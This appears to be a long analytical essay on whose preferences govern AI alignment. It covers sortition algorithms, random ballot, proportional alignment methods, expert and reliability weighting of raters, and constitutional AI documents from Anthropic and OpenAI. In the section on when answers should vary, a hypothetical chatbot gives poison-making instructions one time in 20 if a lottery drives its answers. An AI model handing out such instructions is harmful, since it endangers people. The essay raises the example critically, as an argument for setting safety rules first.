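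Whether to count willingness as part of the draw should depend on why people refuse. Someone who finds the subject dull has turned down a real opportunity. But a carer who would have accepted if the developer had paid for a few hours of help has a legitimate complaint, and reserving 50 seats for other carers doesn't resolve it. Guerrero proposes paying legislators at least $100,000 a year, but Boston Review's reviewer still expects people with inherited wealth to accept more readily than carers or small business owners. Developers have an easier task because people can compare answers at home in their spare time. A developer that offers fair pay, flexible hours and help with language and equipment has a much better case for treating the remaining refusals as choices.

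### Meeting quotas with the most equal chances

In the two-group example, the quotas determine everyone's chances as long as the organiser treats members of each group alike. Real assemblies have quotas for several characteristics, such as age, gender and education, and usually a huge number of panels would satisfy them. Older selection algorithms added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being on it.

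In 2021, Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm that first works out the fairest lottery over valid panels and then uses it to draw a panel. One standard of fairness, maximin, raises the lowest chance of selection among volunteers as high as possible. Their algorithm uses a refinement called leximin. When several lotteries achieve the same lowest chance, leximin picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on upwards.

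In a small example, five people volunteer for three seats on a panel. The panel needs two young people and one old person, with at least one woman and one man.

| Volunteer | Chance under the older algorithm | Chance under leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, young | 58% | 67% |
| Ciara, young | 58% | 67% |
| Dan, young | 83% | 67% |
| Bob, old | 67% | 50% |
| Ella, old | 33% | 50% |

(The paper's supplement gives Dan a 50 percent chance under the older algorithm, but the probabilities it lists for his panels add up to 83 percent.) Equal chances would mean 60 percent for everyone. The quotas rule this out, because Bob and Ella compete for a single seat. The closest a lottery can get is to give Bob and Ella a 50 percent chance each and the three young volunteers, who share two seats, about 67 percent each. Leximin does this.

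With hundreds of volunteers, no computer could list every valid panel. The algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over those, and searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most if added. It adds that panel and repeats until no addition would help. Flanigan and colleagues prove that with n volunteers, there is always a fairest lottery that uses at most n + 1 panels.

They tested the algorithm on data from ten real panels in Europe and North America. Four of them show the range:

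| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten cases, the older algorithm gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of being selected. On the median panel, 46 percent of volunteers had a lower chance under the older algorithm than the least likely volunteer had under leximin.

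The people with the lowest chances tended to have several characteristics that were common among volunteers, such as a university degree. For the unluckiest of them, a greater willingness to volunteer could not have made up for this. Flanigan and colleagues calculate that on a typical panel the unluckiest volunteer was over 100 times less likely to get a seat than the average volunteer. People like her would have to volunteer at 100 times the rate of other people to make up for that, which is impossible when 2 to 5 percent of other people already volunteer.

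Volunteers can also check their chances. For a panel in Michigan, the organisers turned the lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live. Someone who appeared on 47 of them could see that her chance was 4.7 percent.

Under leximin, a volunteer can raise her chances by falsely claiming to belong to a group that is short of volunteers, for instance by lying about her politics. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that leximin is especially vulnerable to this because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. Minimising the highest chance instead leaves many people with no chance. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that leximin's lottery contains few panels, so whether one person is selected may depend heavily on whether another is. Their alternative makes every valid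 panel equally likely, as if the organiser kept drawing names until a group satisfied the quotas. It worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems and tended to produce more varied combinations of characteristics, but individual chances were less equal than under leximin. A second version keeps the individual chances an organiser specifies and makes the draw as random as possible within them.

In crowdwork, nobody can state a person's chance of selection without a list of the people who could be chosen and a known rule for choosing among them. A developer that recruits through a platform or vendor usually has neither, because selection depends on who happens to see the task, who passes the checks and what the vendor decides in private. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances don't justify a lottery to the people who lose it unless they could also easily have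 won. A developer can't honestly tell someone that they could easily have been chosen if its platform doesn't serve their country.

### Drawing lots for the answer

Chance can also enter after people have given their feedback. In lottery voting, or random ballot, everyone votes and one ballot drawn at random decides the result. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, uses it to show that political equality doesn't require majority rule. With 100 voters, each has a 1 percent chance of deciding the result, however the others vote. A permanent minority of 40 would therefore win about four times in ten, whereas under majority rule it would never win.

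Like the lottery over raters that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, random ballot gives people no reason to lie. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that hardly any other rule has this property. If nobody can gain by misreporting a ranking, the rule must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ballot or can choose between only two fixed options. If there are at least three options and such a rule never picks one that everybody ranks below another, it must draw a person, with fixed probabilities, and follow that person's first choice. If it also treats all voters alike, it is random ballot.

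The drawback of random ballot is that it ignores second choices. Suppose 50 people rank three answers A, C, B and the other 50 rank them B, C, A. Everyone might be content with C, but random ballot never selects it. It also gives a 1 percent chance to an answer that one person in 100 likes and the other 99 find repellent.

### Answers in proportion to support

If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other, standard RLHF gives the first answer every time when no penalty holds the model near its starting point. So does Nash learning from human feedback, a newer method that looks for a way of answering that no alternative beats on average. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. They call this population-proportional alignment and require a training method to satisfy four conditions,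 or axioms:

- Ranking an answer higher must never make it less likely.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must favour it.
- Every group of people with the same favourite must get that favourite at least α times as often as the group's share of the population. If α is 1, a group of 30 percent gets its favourite at least 30 percent of the time.
- A group that misreports its preferences can't push its favourite above a limit that depends on the group's size.

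Random ballot meets all four, but it requires everyone's first choice, and comparisons don't always reveal that. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison ends in a tie. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The totals are identical, even though half the raters like A best in the first case and none do in the second.

Kim and colleagues' method therefore estimates the largest size each group could have. People who like A best prefer it in every comparison, so their number can't exceed A's support in its worst comparison. The method gives answers in proportion to these ceilings:

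uᵢ = lowest share of people who prefer answer i, over all its rivals

probability of answer i = uᵢ ÷ Σ uⱼ

In the earlier example, 60 people in 100 ranked three answers A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A. The ceilings are 60, 40 and 0 percent, so the model gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, whereas Borda always chose B and Copeland always chose A. When every comparison is a tie, all three ceilings are 50 percent and the model gives each answer a third of the time, so a group of half the raters gets its favourite only two-thirds as often as it should. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proper share, which is a fifth when there are ten answers.

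The limit on manipulation is loose too. In the worst case, a group with share w can raise its favourite to (1 + w)/2, or 60 percent if the group's share is 20 percent. The method also uses only totals, so if most of the comparisons come from Carla, it will count her as most of the population. Developers would still have to equalise people's contributions first.

No method can both guarantee proportionality and always choose the answer that beats every rival by a majority, when there is one. Kim and colleagues let the developer set the balance between these goals with a number, β, by multiplying each uᵢ by exp(βuᵢ). In the 60–40 example, raising β from 0 to 10 increases A's share from 60 to 92 percent.

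They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model. In the table, the win rate is how often people would prefer the method's choice to a random film or, in the language model test, to the original model's answer. The last column gives α, the share of its proper representation that the worst-served group received.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
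|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional (β = 0) | 60% | 49% |
| Films | Standard RLHF | 78% | 0% |
| Favourite colours | Proportional (β = 0) | 62% | 9% |
| Favourite colours | Direct preference optimization | 86% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | Proportional (β = 0) | 76% | 14% |
| Level of expertise | Direct preference optimization | 77% | 13% |
| Writing style | Proportional (β = 0) | 84% | 50% |
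| Writing style | Direct preference optimization | 85% | 38% |

In the film test, proportionality improved but average satisfaction fell considerably. The evidence for chatbots is weaker, because Kim and colleagues simulated the colour preferences and used GPT-4.1 to make the comparisons for expertise and style. Even with the proportional method, the worst-served group in the colour test got less than a tenth of its share.

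### When should answers vary at random?

Random variation is reasonable when a user could accept any of the possible answers and an unwelcome one does little harm. A chatbot can end a story happily in one conversation and unhappily in another, or recommend either of two good films, because a user who dislikes the result can ask again.

That same freedom to ask again makes lotteries dangerous for safety rules. Suppose 5 percent of people think a chatbot should explain how to make a poison, so a lottery has it do so one time in 20. Someone who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting the instructions. A developer therefore has to set the safety rules first and draw lots only among answers the rules allow. Whoever sets these rules has a great deal of power, so raters or the public may have a stronger claim to a say over the rules than over the choice among allowed answers.

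Questions of fact shouldn't depend on a draw either. If a tenth of raters are wrong about a safe dose, a tenth of patients shouldn't get that wrong answer. Proportionality also doesn't help people with unusually high stakes. In the college example, 20 of 100 users needed to hear about Pell Grants. A proportional chatbot would mention the grants to a random fifth of users, so four in five of the students who needed the money still wouldn't hear about them.

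Some questions have no correct answer but still need a consistent one, such as whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on abortion. For these, the developer could draw one ballot at random, apply the result to everyone for a year, and then draw again. All users would get the same treatment, and a minority that lost one year could win in another.

### Juries that change over time

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a system that draws people instead of answers and replaces them as society's values change. It first learns a few basic reward functions from many people's comparisons. Each person's own reward model is a weighted mixture of these functions, so a developer can add a new person by estimating only her weights, which takes few comparisons. When a user asks something, the language model writes several answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks the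 answers, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Every juror has one vote, so Carla's 80 comparisons would make the model of her preferences more accurate but give it no extra votes. Whether people have an equal chance of joining the jury depends on how the developer selects jurors. Freedman's test jury had equal numbers of jurors from each period of history, so someone from a period with more candidates would have had a lower chance of being selected.

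To keep the jury current, the developer recruits new people at regular intervals and drops those recruited more than a set number of intervals ago. If ω is the number of intervals it keeps and δ is the most that society's values can shift in one interval, the distance between the jury's values and society's is at most

error in estimating jurors' preferences + error from sampling few people + (ω − 1) × δ ÷ 2

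Keeping people longer makes the jury larger and more representative of the whole period, but also more out of date.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with invented weights for six moral values such as care, equality and respect for authority. Models estimated from 20 comparisons each ordered pairs of answers correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, this happened on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, two rules favoured the 16th-century jury's choice and two favoured the 20th-century jury's.

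The outcome also depended on which jurors were drawn. Freedman drew 200 mixed juries for each question, and under the main voting rule the most frequent winner on the marriage question won only 41 percent of the time. A larger jury should vary less, and adding votes takes little computation once the developer has people's comparisons. These results come from made-up people and three questions, so they illustrate the design but don't show how real juries would behave. In a real system, a juror's model would also keep voting according to her old views after she changed her mind, until the developer removed it or asked her again.

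## Should experts and reliable raters count for more?

Equal votes and lotteries give someone who knows a subject no more say than someone who is guessing. If a user asks a chatbot how much of a medicine a child can safely take, most people would want a pharmacist's judgment of the answer to count for more than a layperson's. A developer can hire experts for such questions, or keep a mixed pool of raters and give more weight to those who seem most reliable.

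### The case for competence

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that almost everyone should have a vote but some people should have more than one. When two people share an interest in a decision and disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it worse for the person with better judgment to yield. He considered having a smaller voice very different from having none, and wrote that everyone resents having no voice but only a fool minds that a better-informed opinion counts for more.

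Mill limited the scheme to shared concerns, not private ones. He thought wealth was a bad basis for extra votes but accepted skilled occupations and degrees, and he wanted anyone, however poor, to be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination. He also insisted that educated voters never have enough votes to outweigh everybody else. He conceded that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, and that such comparisons work only roughly and between large groups. Giving each rater a reliability score means attempting the comparison between individuals that he thought impossible.

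The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he argues that when a high-stakes decision is forced on people, competent people must make it competently. A defendant can object to an ignorant jury even if most juries are competent. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, stays closer to Mill and would let as many people as possible vote but weight their votes by competence. A developer following Mulligan would keep the stranger in the pool but give the pharmacist more weight.

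### What the best weights are

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Each rater is right with a known probability p, and the raters make their mistakes independently. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that the group is most likely to be right if each person's vote has the weight

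weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time is nine times as likely to choose an answer if it is right as if it is wrong, so her vote multiplies the odds in its favour by 9. A vote from someone who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

| Rater | Accuracy | Weight (natural logarithm) |
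|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 2.20 |
| Second | 60% | 0.41 |
| Third | 60% | 0.41 |

By simple majority, these three reach the right answer 79.2 percent of the time. All three are right 32.4 percent of the time, the first and exactly one other are right 43.2 percent of the time, and the second and third correctly outvote the first 3.6 percent of the time. With the best weights, the second and third have a combined weight of only 0.81, which is less than the first's, so the first decides alone and the group is right 90 percent of the time. *Are Two Better than One* shows more generally that majority rule among three people beats leaving the decision to the best of them if each person's weight is less than the other two combined.

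Less accurate people can still help. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two people are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. With equal votes the group is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than relying on one of the best two alone. With the best weights it is right 92.7 percent of the time, because the two best people decide when they agree and the other three decide when they don't. The mathematics therefore supports keeping everyone who does better than a coin toss. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the answer she rejected.

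The developer rarely knows p, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) treats estimating it as a separate problem. Small errors in the estimates can matter a lot. If three raters are right 70, 60 and 55 percent of the time, the first should decide alone. If the third is right 65 percent of the time instead, all three should have equal votes. A test of 20 questions can't reliably distinguish 55 from 65 percent, because luck alone typically moves a score by about 11 points, so two raters could lose all their influence because one of them scored badly by chance.

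Experts may also make the same mistakes as one another. If three pharmacists learned from the same outdated textbook, adding their weights counts one piece of evidence three times. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating such people as a bloc, working out how accurate the bloc is, and weighting it as if it were one person.

### When there is no right answer

If raters are choosing the kinder of two condolence messages, p is undefined until someone specifies what counts as a correct choice. Shapley and Grofman propose defining it as the choice that a majority of an infinitely large population would make. The theorem then applies again, but a rater is now "accurate" when she agrees with that majority.

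Suppose Ben, who likes long answers, sides with the majority on only 30 percent of questions. His weight is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so whenever he chooses a long answer, the rule counts his choice as support for the brief one. This is a sensible way to predict what most people like, but a perverse way to share influence, because Ben would do better by not taking part.

When people assess one another's accuracy, they can also end up measuring agreement instead. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time will agree with an expert who is right 90 percent of the time on 58 percent of questions, and with one who is right 60 percent of the time on 52 percent. The judge ranks the two experts correctly but underestimates the gap between them. A judge who is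 right 40 percent of the time will agree with the better expert on 42 percent of questions and the worse one on 48 percent, and so will rank them backwards. On a question of values, judges who use this method will give the most weight to people who share their views.

### Does being right make someone the boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that they should therefore rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor is allowed to treat a patient mainly because the patient consents, but most citizens have never consented to rule by experts. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument Estlund opposes in steps, the last of which he attacks: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know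 should rule.

Estlund argues that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Many mistaken views qualify, though crazy and vicious ones don't. Even if Catholic doctrine were true, its truth would not justify forcing atheists to live by it, because they can reasonably doubt it. Estlund still thinks knowledge matters, because if only fairness counted, a coin toss would be as good as an election. He holds that part of democracy's authority comes from making better decisions than chance would.

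The strength of this objection depends on the raters' role. When pharmacists supply evidence about doses, the developer still makes the decisions, so the pharmacists' accuracy is reason enough to give them extra weight. But if raters decide whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on abortion, extra weight gives some of them more power over everyone else, and having a doctorate isn't a reason for others to accept that. Brennan's principle is also weaker here than in politics, because it concerns decisions imposed by force, and most people can ignore a chatbot's answer.

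Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two objections that the standard view in democratic theory treats as fatal to epistocracy. The first is that people reasonably disagree about who is competent. The second, the demographic objection, is that even a more competent group may have biases that lead it to worse decisions. Estlund's version of the second objection, in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), is that researchers can correct for the effects of race, class, gender and religion on educated people's opinions, but other factors nobody has thought of may also accompany education. He didn't say these doubts were right, only that a reasonable citizen could have them.

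Ingham and Wiens argue that selecting people for competence can itself cause shared mistakes, because those who pass will often be more likely to have some other trait that misleads them. Imagine that a vendor tests raters on housing law and many of those who pass are landlords. They know the law better than other candidates, but may also share a view of what tenants deserve. Their mistakes then all favor the same side, and weights calculated as if the mistakes were independent make the group more confident in those mistakes.

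Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that fairness doesn't require equal votes for all, that some kinds of epistocracy avoid the objection, and that the objection to the other kinds relies on questionable factual assumptions. A developer could test those assumptions on its own raters. For example, it could have tenants' advisers verify a sample of answers about evictions, then check whether the heavily weighted raters made more mistakes in landlords' favour than the other raters did.

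### Two ways to weight by reliability

Two methods from 2026 build reliability into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. For each comparison, DPO calculates a margin:

d = β × (log(new(preferred) ÷ old(preferred)) − log(new(rejected) ÷ old(rejected)))

Here "new" is the probability that the model now gives an answer, "old" is the probability before this training began, and β is a constant. The loss is log(1 + exp(−d)), so training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Reward models use the same loss, with the gap between scores in place of the margin d. Both treat every comparison as equally reliable.

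Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each rater is. They assume that every comparison has a hidden "true preference", which they describe as a statistical summary and not as the one correct answer. They estimate how often each rater picks the first answer, the second or a tie, given each possible true preference. Working only from the raters' choices, they guess the true preferences, use them to estimate each rater's reliability, use those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

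The method then trains the model on the preferences it inferred, leaving out ties, and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of about 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets about 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested this on two datasets and two fairly small models. On MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, a Llama model trained with their method scored 46.6 percent on a benchmark of difficult requests, up from 43.7 percent with ordinary DPO. For a stronger Qwen model, the score fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each judgment's position in the list in place of a rater's identity, and the reliability they estimated may not belong to any one person.

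In MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores went mainly to people who had judged very few comparisons. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data rather than poor work, but a low score reduces a person's influence whatever its cause. The share of comparisons treated as ties, and so left out, also rose from 12 to 29 percent.

A method that learns how often each rater agrees with the inferred preference can count a consistent dissenter's votes against the answers she chooses. Suppose Dana chooses the opposite of the inferred preference 80 percent of the time. Her vote for answer B then multiplies the odds that A is the true preference by four, which would raise A's probability from 50 to 80 percent. If two other, equally reliable raters disagree about A and B, Dana's vote for B makes the method choose A. This corrects her mistake if she has confused the two buttons, but it misrepresents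 her if she has unusual tastes. If she dissents only about religion, her overall record may stay good enough for her votes to count toward the answers she chooses, but the other raters will still outvote her on religion.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give a weight, w, to each comparison instead of each rater. The evidence comes from the language model itself. The researchers first train it by ordinary DPO, then look for comparisons in which the trained model strongly favours the answer that the rater rejected. They reduce the weight of those comparisons and train again. The weight enters through

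chance of the recorded choice = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

where p is the model's estimate of the probability that people really prefer the chosen answer. A weight of 1 takes the choice at face value, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a language model by randomly reversing some of 19,852 comparisons. An AI judge then compared each resulting model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original comparisons, so a 50 percent win rate means the two models were equally good.

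| Comparisons reversed | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

The models improved even though the method was poor at finding the reversed comparisons. It flagged about 30 percent of them, along with 11 to 13 percent of the untouched ones, so at best half of its flags were correct. Luo and colleagues therefore used settings that give suspicious comparisons less weight but don't reverse them. They also prove a limit on how well any test can detect a reversal from a single judgment. If 88 percent of people prefer one answer, even an ideal test that knew this figure would misclassify 12 percent of judgments when untouched and reversed ones were equally common.

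Dissent tends to follow a pattern, unlike random reversals. Under the ordinary loss, comparisons that contradict the model's prediction change the model most, which is how Ben gained so much influence from ten comparisons. Reliability-weighted DPO gives those comparisons less weight, so Ben could lose much of his influence without anyone looking at his work or even knowing which comparisons were his. He would be less likely to lose it if enough people shared his view for the model to learn it in the first round of training.

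Developers can also use a small set of comparisons they trust to decide how much weight to give other comparisons. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, did this with 155,577 comparisons from users of the chatbot-rating site Arena. They set the weights using 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. The reward model trained with these weights had 15 percent lower loss on new questions in those subjects than one trained without them. This method makes good sense where answers are right or wrong. But if a developer used its own staff's political preferences as the trusted set, users who agreed with the staff would gain influence at the expense of other users.

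### Would modeling each person separately help?

A developer could avoid deciding who is reliable by predicting each rater's judgments separately, as jury learning does. But Lowmanstone and colleagues found in October 2026 that such algorithms predict a rater's judgments more accurately when the rater's opinions are common. They measured each person's disagreement as the share of other raters who rated a text differently, averaged over texts. The pattern held when they left out any one family of algorithms.

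If a jury of personal models included Ben's, that model would therefore imitate him relatively poorly. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. That advice suits questions with right answers, but on other questions it may improve accuracy only by discouraging opinions that are hard for the models to predict.

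### First-hand experience as expertise

People without formal qualifications can have some of the most useful knowledge about harm. Coyne's point that some people can foresee harms that outsiders miss comes from standpoint epistemology, the theory that people's social position affects what they can know. This is a philosophical argument, not a finding about raters, but examples are easy to find. Someone who has left a violent partner may know that a shared phone bill lists every number she called. If a chatbot tells a user to ring a helpline from the family phone, she could spot a danger that other raters miss.

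Suppose one rater objects because she knows a fact that the other nine lack. She is unreliable by any measure based on agreement, but the nine votes are weak evidence against her because all nine people lack the same fact. Her objection counts as knowledge because she can state something that others could check and that would probably change their minds. The same is true of a person who recognises a phrase as a coded insult.

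Suppose that ten raters all understand a joke about a religion, know how believers usually react to it, and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it. A believer among them may think the hurt matters more than the humour, but she doesn't know anything relevant that the others don't.

Many cases fall between these two. People who have been the target of such jokes know how it feels, and outsiders can learn this only by listening to them. But one person's experience can show that a harm exists, not how common it is. Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement within demographic groups about which answers were toxic, so a developer who wants to know how many believers a joke would upset needs to ask a good sample of them.

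Group membership is a rough guide to experience. If a developer doubles the weight of every woman's judgments about harassment, women who have never been harassed gain extra influence, while men who have been harassed do not. Asking raters about their experiences would be more accurate but more intrusive, and some people might lie to make their judgments count for more.

A believer who disagrees with other raters but knows no more than they do may still deserve extra influence, because she has more at stake in how chatbots treat her religion. That stake remains after she explains it, but knowledge can be passed on. Once the developer adds the warning about phone bills to its guidelines, any careful rater can apply it, and the woman who supplied it no longer needs extra weight on that point. Developers should therefore ask raters for reasons as well as choices, since a comparison alone would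 show that one person in ten rejected the helpline answer but not why.

### Can one task separate facts from values?

Giving experts extra weight is easiest to defend if the weight applies only to facts. Suppose one answer about a child's fever gives the right dose curtly, and another gives a slightly wrong dose with kind reassurance. A pharmacist prefers the first. If her comparison has a weight of 2.20 because she knows about doses, her tolerance for curtness gets the same weight. It is impossible to tell from this one choice how much the dose and the tone each influenced her.

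Coyne's proposal to split such tasks would help. The developer could ask pharmacists whether each dose is right, then ask everyone which answer they would prefer if both doses were right, and weight those preferences equally. Coyne also cites research in which judging qualities separately gave better results than judging answers as a whole.

Even "Is this dose safe?" involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much certainty is enough. That judgement can be kept separate from the raters' weights. Shapley and Grofman note that if a group has reason to favour one option in advance, it should require more than a bare majority of the weight for the other option, but leave each person's weight unchanged. Suppose calling a dangerous dose safe is ten times as bad as calling a safe dose dangerous. The group should then answer "safe" only if the weight in favour exceeds the weight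 against by at least ln 10, or about 2.30. The 90 percent rater's weight of 2.20 is no longer enough, so both of the 60 percent raters must agree with her. Pharmacists should count for more in the vote, but their training gives them no special right to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

A rater who calls an answer "harmful" is both predicting what will happen and judging how bad that would be. A developer can ask about the two separately, but a rater's view on one may still influence the other. Someone who disapproves of recreational drugs, for instance, may overestimate how dangerous they are.

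A developer could test whether raters' values affect their answers to factual questions by asking two random halves of its raters to rate the physical danger of the same dose of the same drug to the same patient. It would tell one half that the patient took the drug for toothache and the other that she took it to get high. The danger is the same in both cases, so if the second half rates it higher, the raters' values are affecting their answers. Giving extra weight to accurate raters would then give extra weight to some people's values too.

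Separating questions of fact from questions about what a chatbot should say is sometimes simple in principle, but still leaves the main dispute unresolved. In Coyne's example of the 2020 US presidential election, a historian's expertise is relevant to who won, but it doesn't entitle her to extra votes on whether a chatbot should say so.

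## Who has influence when written principles replace ratings?

A developer's staff can write a rule, such as "state the official result when a user asks who won the 2020 election", and have a model judge thousands of answers by it, instead of asking historians or anyone else to judge them one at a time. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI, with a "constitution" of written principles. Researchers call the wider practice of training on a model's judgments reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

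### How a sentence becomes training data

Anthropic's original method had two stages. In the first, a language model answered a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model gave two answers to each prompt, and a judging model chose the one that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, as it would on raters' comparisons. Crowdworkers still compared answers for helpfulness, so the principles replaced human comparisons only for harmlessness.

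The authors of the principles gain a great deal of influence. If a judging model makes 150,000 comparisons using 75 principles, each principle governs about 2,000 of them, 25 times as many as Carla made. The number of principles on a subject matters too, because on average the reward model learns

chance of preferring A = (1/K) × Σ pₖ

where K is the number of principles and pₖ is the chance that the judging model picks answer A under principle k. Suppose it picks A 90 percent of the time under a principle about candour and 20 percent of the time under one about kindness. The average is 55 percent, so A gets the higher score. If the authors add a second principle about kindness in different words, the average falls to 43 percent and B wins.

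Much also depends on the judging model's earlier training. When a principle rules out "harmful" answers, the model interprets that word using what it learned in pre-training and any later training. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares models to judges, who turn to considerations such as justice or policy when rules and precedents support more than one result. He notes that this raises the question of whose values they should apply.

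People who rated answers years ago may still have influence when a model judges answers by written principles. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had a model rank answers by the company's written rules and acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted those rules. Nobody can cap or equalise the past raters' influence, because the new judgments don't record whose preferences shaped them.

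### Who writes the documents?

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a new constitution for its Claude models. According to the document, its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and the other listed authors are Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. Because Claude models contributed, people who shaped earlier versions of Claude may indirectly affect the text that trains later ones.

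Chalkidis found that documents published up to August 2025 often left it unclear who had chosen a model's objectives. Claude's constitution improves on this by naming its authors, although Anthropic thanks "external reviewers" in the acknowledgements without naming them. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic wrote that all of Claude's other training should be consistent with the constitution, and that publishing it would help people give useful feedback.

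Some people took up the invitation. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommended defining the constitution's ethical terms by reference to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's 2023 constitution already drew on the Declaration. Borrowing from a text that many governments have endorsed gives a principle some authority from outside the company, although the company still chooses what to borrow. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that much of the document is deliberately vague, so a lot depends on how Anthropic trains Claude to follow it, and that the company has disclosed too little about that training.

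OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also says it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, published criticism and consultations. The Spec sets targets for behaviour, and the company uses several training techniques to reach them, so it isn't a constitution in the sense of Anthropic's 2022 method.

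In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. Its reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, was that models need to understand human values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. This leaves more to the model's interpretation, and so gives more influence to whatever shaped that interpretation.

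The update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) says the deletions included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he considers more than matters of style. Whichever view is right, OpenAI's staff classified these instructions as style for everyone who uses the models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company promised to keep learning from feedback, but doesn't mention any public consultation on the five values.

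### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic tested whether the public could write the principles. With the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, it recruited about 1,000 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the participants used Polis, an online system in which people propose statements and vote on one another's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person, so most people saw only a small fraction of the proposals.

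Polis also sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. It measures a statement's consensus across groups by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for statements that have few votes. Because the measure uses shares, a group of 200 people would have about as much weight as a group of 800.

| Statement | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Total supporters | Consensus score |
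|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 800 | 0.64 |
| Second | 95% | 50% | 860 | 0.48 |

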